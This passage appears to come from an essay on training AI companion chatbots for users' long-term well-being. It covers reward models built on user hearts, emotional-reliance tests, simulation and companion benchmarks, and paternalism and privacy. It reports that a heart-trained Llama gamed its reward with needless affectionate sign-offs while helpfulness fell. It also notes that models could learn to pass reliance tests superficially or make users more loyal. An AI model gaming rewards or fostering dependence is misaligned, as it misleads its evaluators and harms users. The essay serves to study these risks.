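Meta has tried this with a chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, looked for a reaction to Meta AI's answers that predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. Heart emojis were the best predictor. When the share of first-day answers that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it, along with rewards for helpfulness and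 safety, to train versions of Llama.

In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so this version also began saying things like "bye, sending love!" when there was no reason to. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

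The model had learned to get hearts from users, and the test didn't show that anyone stayed longer as a result. The change might have suited Nina, since both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. But that was luck, because the same method could have taught the model to prolong conversations if users had tended to leave hearts in the middle of long ones.

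### Testing for dependence before release

A developer can also leave the training reward unchanged and refuse to release a model that encourages dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI added "emotional reliance" to its standard safety tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's policy in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, up from 50% for the previous version. The company estimates that replies that fell short of the policy became about 80% less common in real use. OpenAI kept the test in its safety review of GPT-5.1.

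This is a large improvement, but the test measures replies, not their effects on users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that a language model checks whether each reply breaks the rules on unhealthy attachment. A moderately warm companion might pass every time and still leave its users more attached after a month, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A company that trains a model to pass such a test can also teach it to recite a line about valuing real friends without changing much else.

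Simulation could cover longer periods without putting anyone at risk. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) has an AI judge score each simulated day, trace the causes of later problems, and then revise its earlier scores. A reply that seemed kind at first can then lose marks for what it led to days later. But a model can do well in the simulation and still harm real people if they become attached in ways that the simulated user does not.

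### A mode optimized for well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for training on later outcomes in *Position* (August 2026). They argue that every provider should offer at least one widely available mode optimized for users' long-term well-being. Users would have to opt in, and the ordinary assistant would stay as it is for coding, summaries and similar work.

In this mode, users would choose a role for the model. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. If the model pushed back, it would have to explain why briefly, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. Providers would ask volunteers follow-up questions days or weeks later, at first only to evaluate the mode. They would train on the answers only after checking that the answers measured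 something worthwhile.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a person who may not be interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one evening, but after several weeks of it the user may have put off facing the truth. The paper describes three kinds of training signal that could catch this:

| Signal | Cost | Main weakness |
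|---|---|---|
| Score each reply for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty | Low | The habits may not lead to better outcomes |
| Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out | Medium | Someone must first define a good outcome |
| Compare whole histories and prefer those that end with less regret or more clarity | High | Each comparison takes weeks or months to collect |

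The paper doesn't report training such a model, so the best experimental support for the idea is still the shopping chatbot. Training on shopping advice also seems to reduce flattery only slightly. The shopping model trained on hindsight scored 0.667 on a standard sycophancy test, compared with 0.685 before training (lower is better).

### Who decides what is good for the user?

Critics worry that this kind of training is paternalistic. A companion that sends Nina to bed because its maker disapproves of late nights is treating her like a child. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that a user has authorized from goals that others set for her. Some of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If Nina chose the bedtime, the companion is following her instructions.

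That answers the objection in the morning, but she may want to cancel the instructions at eleven. Anderson and colleagues would let her overrule the coach at any time, which protects her freedom but makes the coach about as easy to dismiss as a pop-up. A delay is a better compromise. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, new limits took effect the next day. A companion could also wait until the next day to change its role, except in emergencies. Some people would still find this intolerable, so the delay should be optional.

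People also disagree about what well-being is. Laukkonen and colleagues group the main theories into four families, each of which implies a different way to judge Nina's late conversation. On a hedonic theory, its value depends on how much she enjoyed it and how tired she felt the next day. On a desire theory, it depends on whether the conversation fits what she wants on reflection. On an objective-list theory, some things are good for her whether she wants them or not, so an evening with her sister might count for more. On a perfectionist theory, it depends on whether she is developing qualities such as self-mastery.

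*Echo-N1* (2025), which describes training a companion with reinforcement learning, concludes that companionship is too subjective for one standard based on the average user. Even the clinicians who helped OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a single response was desirable.

These disagreements are a strong reason not to give everyone the same "healthy" companion, but a weaker reason to train on immediate approval. That approach is also based on a view of well-being, in which only what people like at the time counts. A developer could avoid much of the dispute by asking whether users kept to their own plans, though this wouldn't help someone whose plans are based on a mistake.

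Follow-ups also raise a privacy problem, because they connect intimate conversations to users' later lives. Anderson and colleagues reply that providers should collect as little as possible, and only from volunteers. A yes or no at breakfast reveals much less than the conversation the company already stores. That answer would still be valuable to advertisers, so users would need a guarantee that the company used it for nothing else.

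Slow feedback is a practical obstacle. If a company updates its model every month but collects ratings after three, the ratings apply to a version it has already replaced. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest looking for early signs of long-term benefit, such as whether people feel more capable and more connected to others, or can do more without the AI's help. But a model can learn to target each of these signs, as Meta's model did with hearts, so a company would have to keep checking them against the later ratings.

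### When the companion changes the judge

The hardest objection is that a companion can change the standards its user later judges it by. After talking to a warm chatbot, people in Kirk and colleagues' trial placed it 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and became somewhat more likely to believe that AI can really be conscious. Those who felt sadder about parting from their chatbot were more likely to want AI companionship in the future. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may rate it highly out of loyalty, and a model trained on such ratings would learn to make users more loyal.

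Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because it gives the companion more time to influence its user. Asking people beforehand avoids that influence but ignores what they learn from using the companion. Shi and colleagues found that even people who had wanted to talk to a human had a higher opinion of AI support after trying it.

A fairer test would give some people a warm companion for a month and others a cooler one, swap them for a second month, and then ask everyone which they would keep. If both groups chose the same one, the developer could be fairly confident in the result. If each group preferred whichever it had used first, their choices would mostly reflect habit. A break of a few weeks from both companions before the final question would help separate missing a companion from valuing it.

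Letting users choose a personality avoids setting a single standard for everyone, and ChatGPT already lets people adjust its warmth. But Kirk and colleagues point out that these seemingly superficial choices can affect how attached people become. An app could ask users to choose again after a month, in the daytime, and tell them how their use has changed since they first chose.

### Could one company do this alone?

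The shopping experiment is encouraging for a company that wants to go first, because training on hindsight barely lowered the model's immediate ratings. Users can find honest advice as pleasant as false advice until their purchase arrives. The disadvantage is more visible with companions. If a company made its chatbot much less warm while rivals kept theirs warm, it would face something like the 11-point gap whenever a new customer compared them.

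OpenAI's work on emotional reliance was an easier case. The company estimated that only about 3 in 10,000 messages suggested heightened attachment, so changing the replies to them affected few conversations. Reducing flattery or warmth for everyone affects far more people. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the protests and the later complaint that the model wasn't connecting with users suggest how a company might be pressured to reverse such a change.

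Making the mode optional would limit the loss of revenue. If a fifth of users chose it and halved their time in the app, total use would fall by 10%. A company funded by advertising would lose about a tenth of its revenue, while one that charges a fixed fee would lose nothing unless customers canceled. But the mode wouldn't help users who don't know they need it.

A company could also have customers make the comparison later. If the free trial lasted a month instead of an evening, buyers would decide after some of the novelty had worn off.

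### What buyers could compare

Customers can't reward a companion that encourages less attachment unless they can identify one. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point for identifying one. It used an AI model to play four users, including a student and a recently widowed retiree. In most of the 800 conversations, these simulated users grew steadily more attached to the chatbot. The same model scored each of the chatbot's replies from 0 (maintaining a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the attachment), with 1 as neutral.

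| Company | Models | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14, 0.26 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 | 0.39, 0.40 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80, 0.82 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, an older Grok Fast | 0.82, 0.99 |

Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, which suggests that the company's training choices matter more than size. A Claude model played the users and gave these scores, but GPT-5.2 ranked the models in almost the same order when it judged the same conversations, so bias towards Claude models in the scoring probably doesn't explain the ranking. The size of the gaps depended much more on the judge. The highest average was 7.1 times the lowest in Claude's scores and 2.4 times in GPT-5.2's, so buyers have more reason to trust the ranking than the size of the gaps.

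The test also used conversations of no more than 12 exchanges. It covered only general assistants, so it wouldn't help someone choose between companion apps such as Replika and Chai.

Benchmarks also define a good companion differently, so a company could truthfully advertise whichever result suited it. *INTIMA* (2025) sorts replies by whether they reinforce companionship, maintain boundaries or do neither. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) counts willingness to continue the relationship as a mark of quality, so a model could rise in its ranking by encouraging attachment that *CoMPASS* would penalize. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to separate warmth from substance, such as challenging someone at the right time. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom.

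Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode is optimized for, how often it agrees and disagrees with users, and whether an update has changed this. Buyers would also benefit from knowing how often users keep to the limits they set, how many are glad the next morning that they talked for as long as they did, and how many would choose the companion again after a month without it.

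An independent body would need to choose whom to ask, since a company could otherwise survey only its happiest customers. It would also have to allow for differences between users. Very lonely people might report more regret about their companion than office workers do about theirs, even if the lonely people's companion treats its users better.
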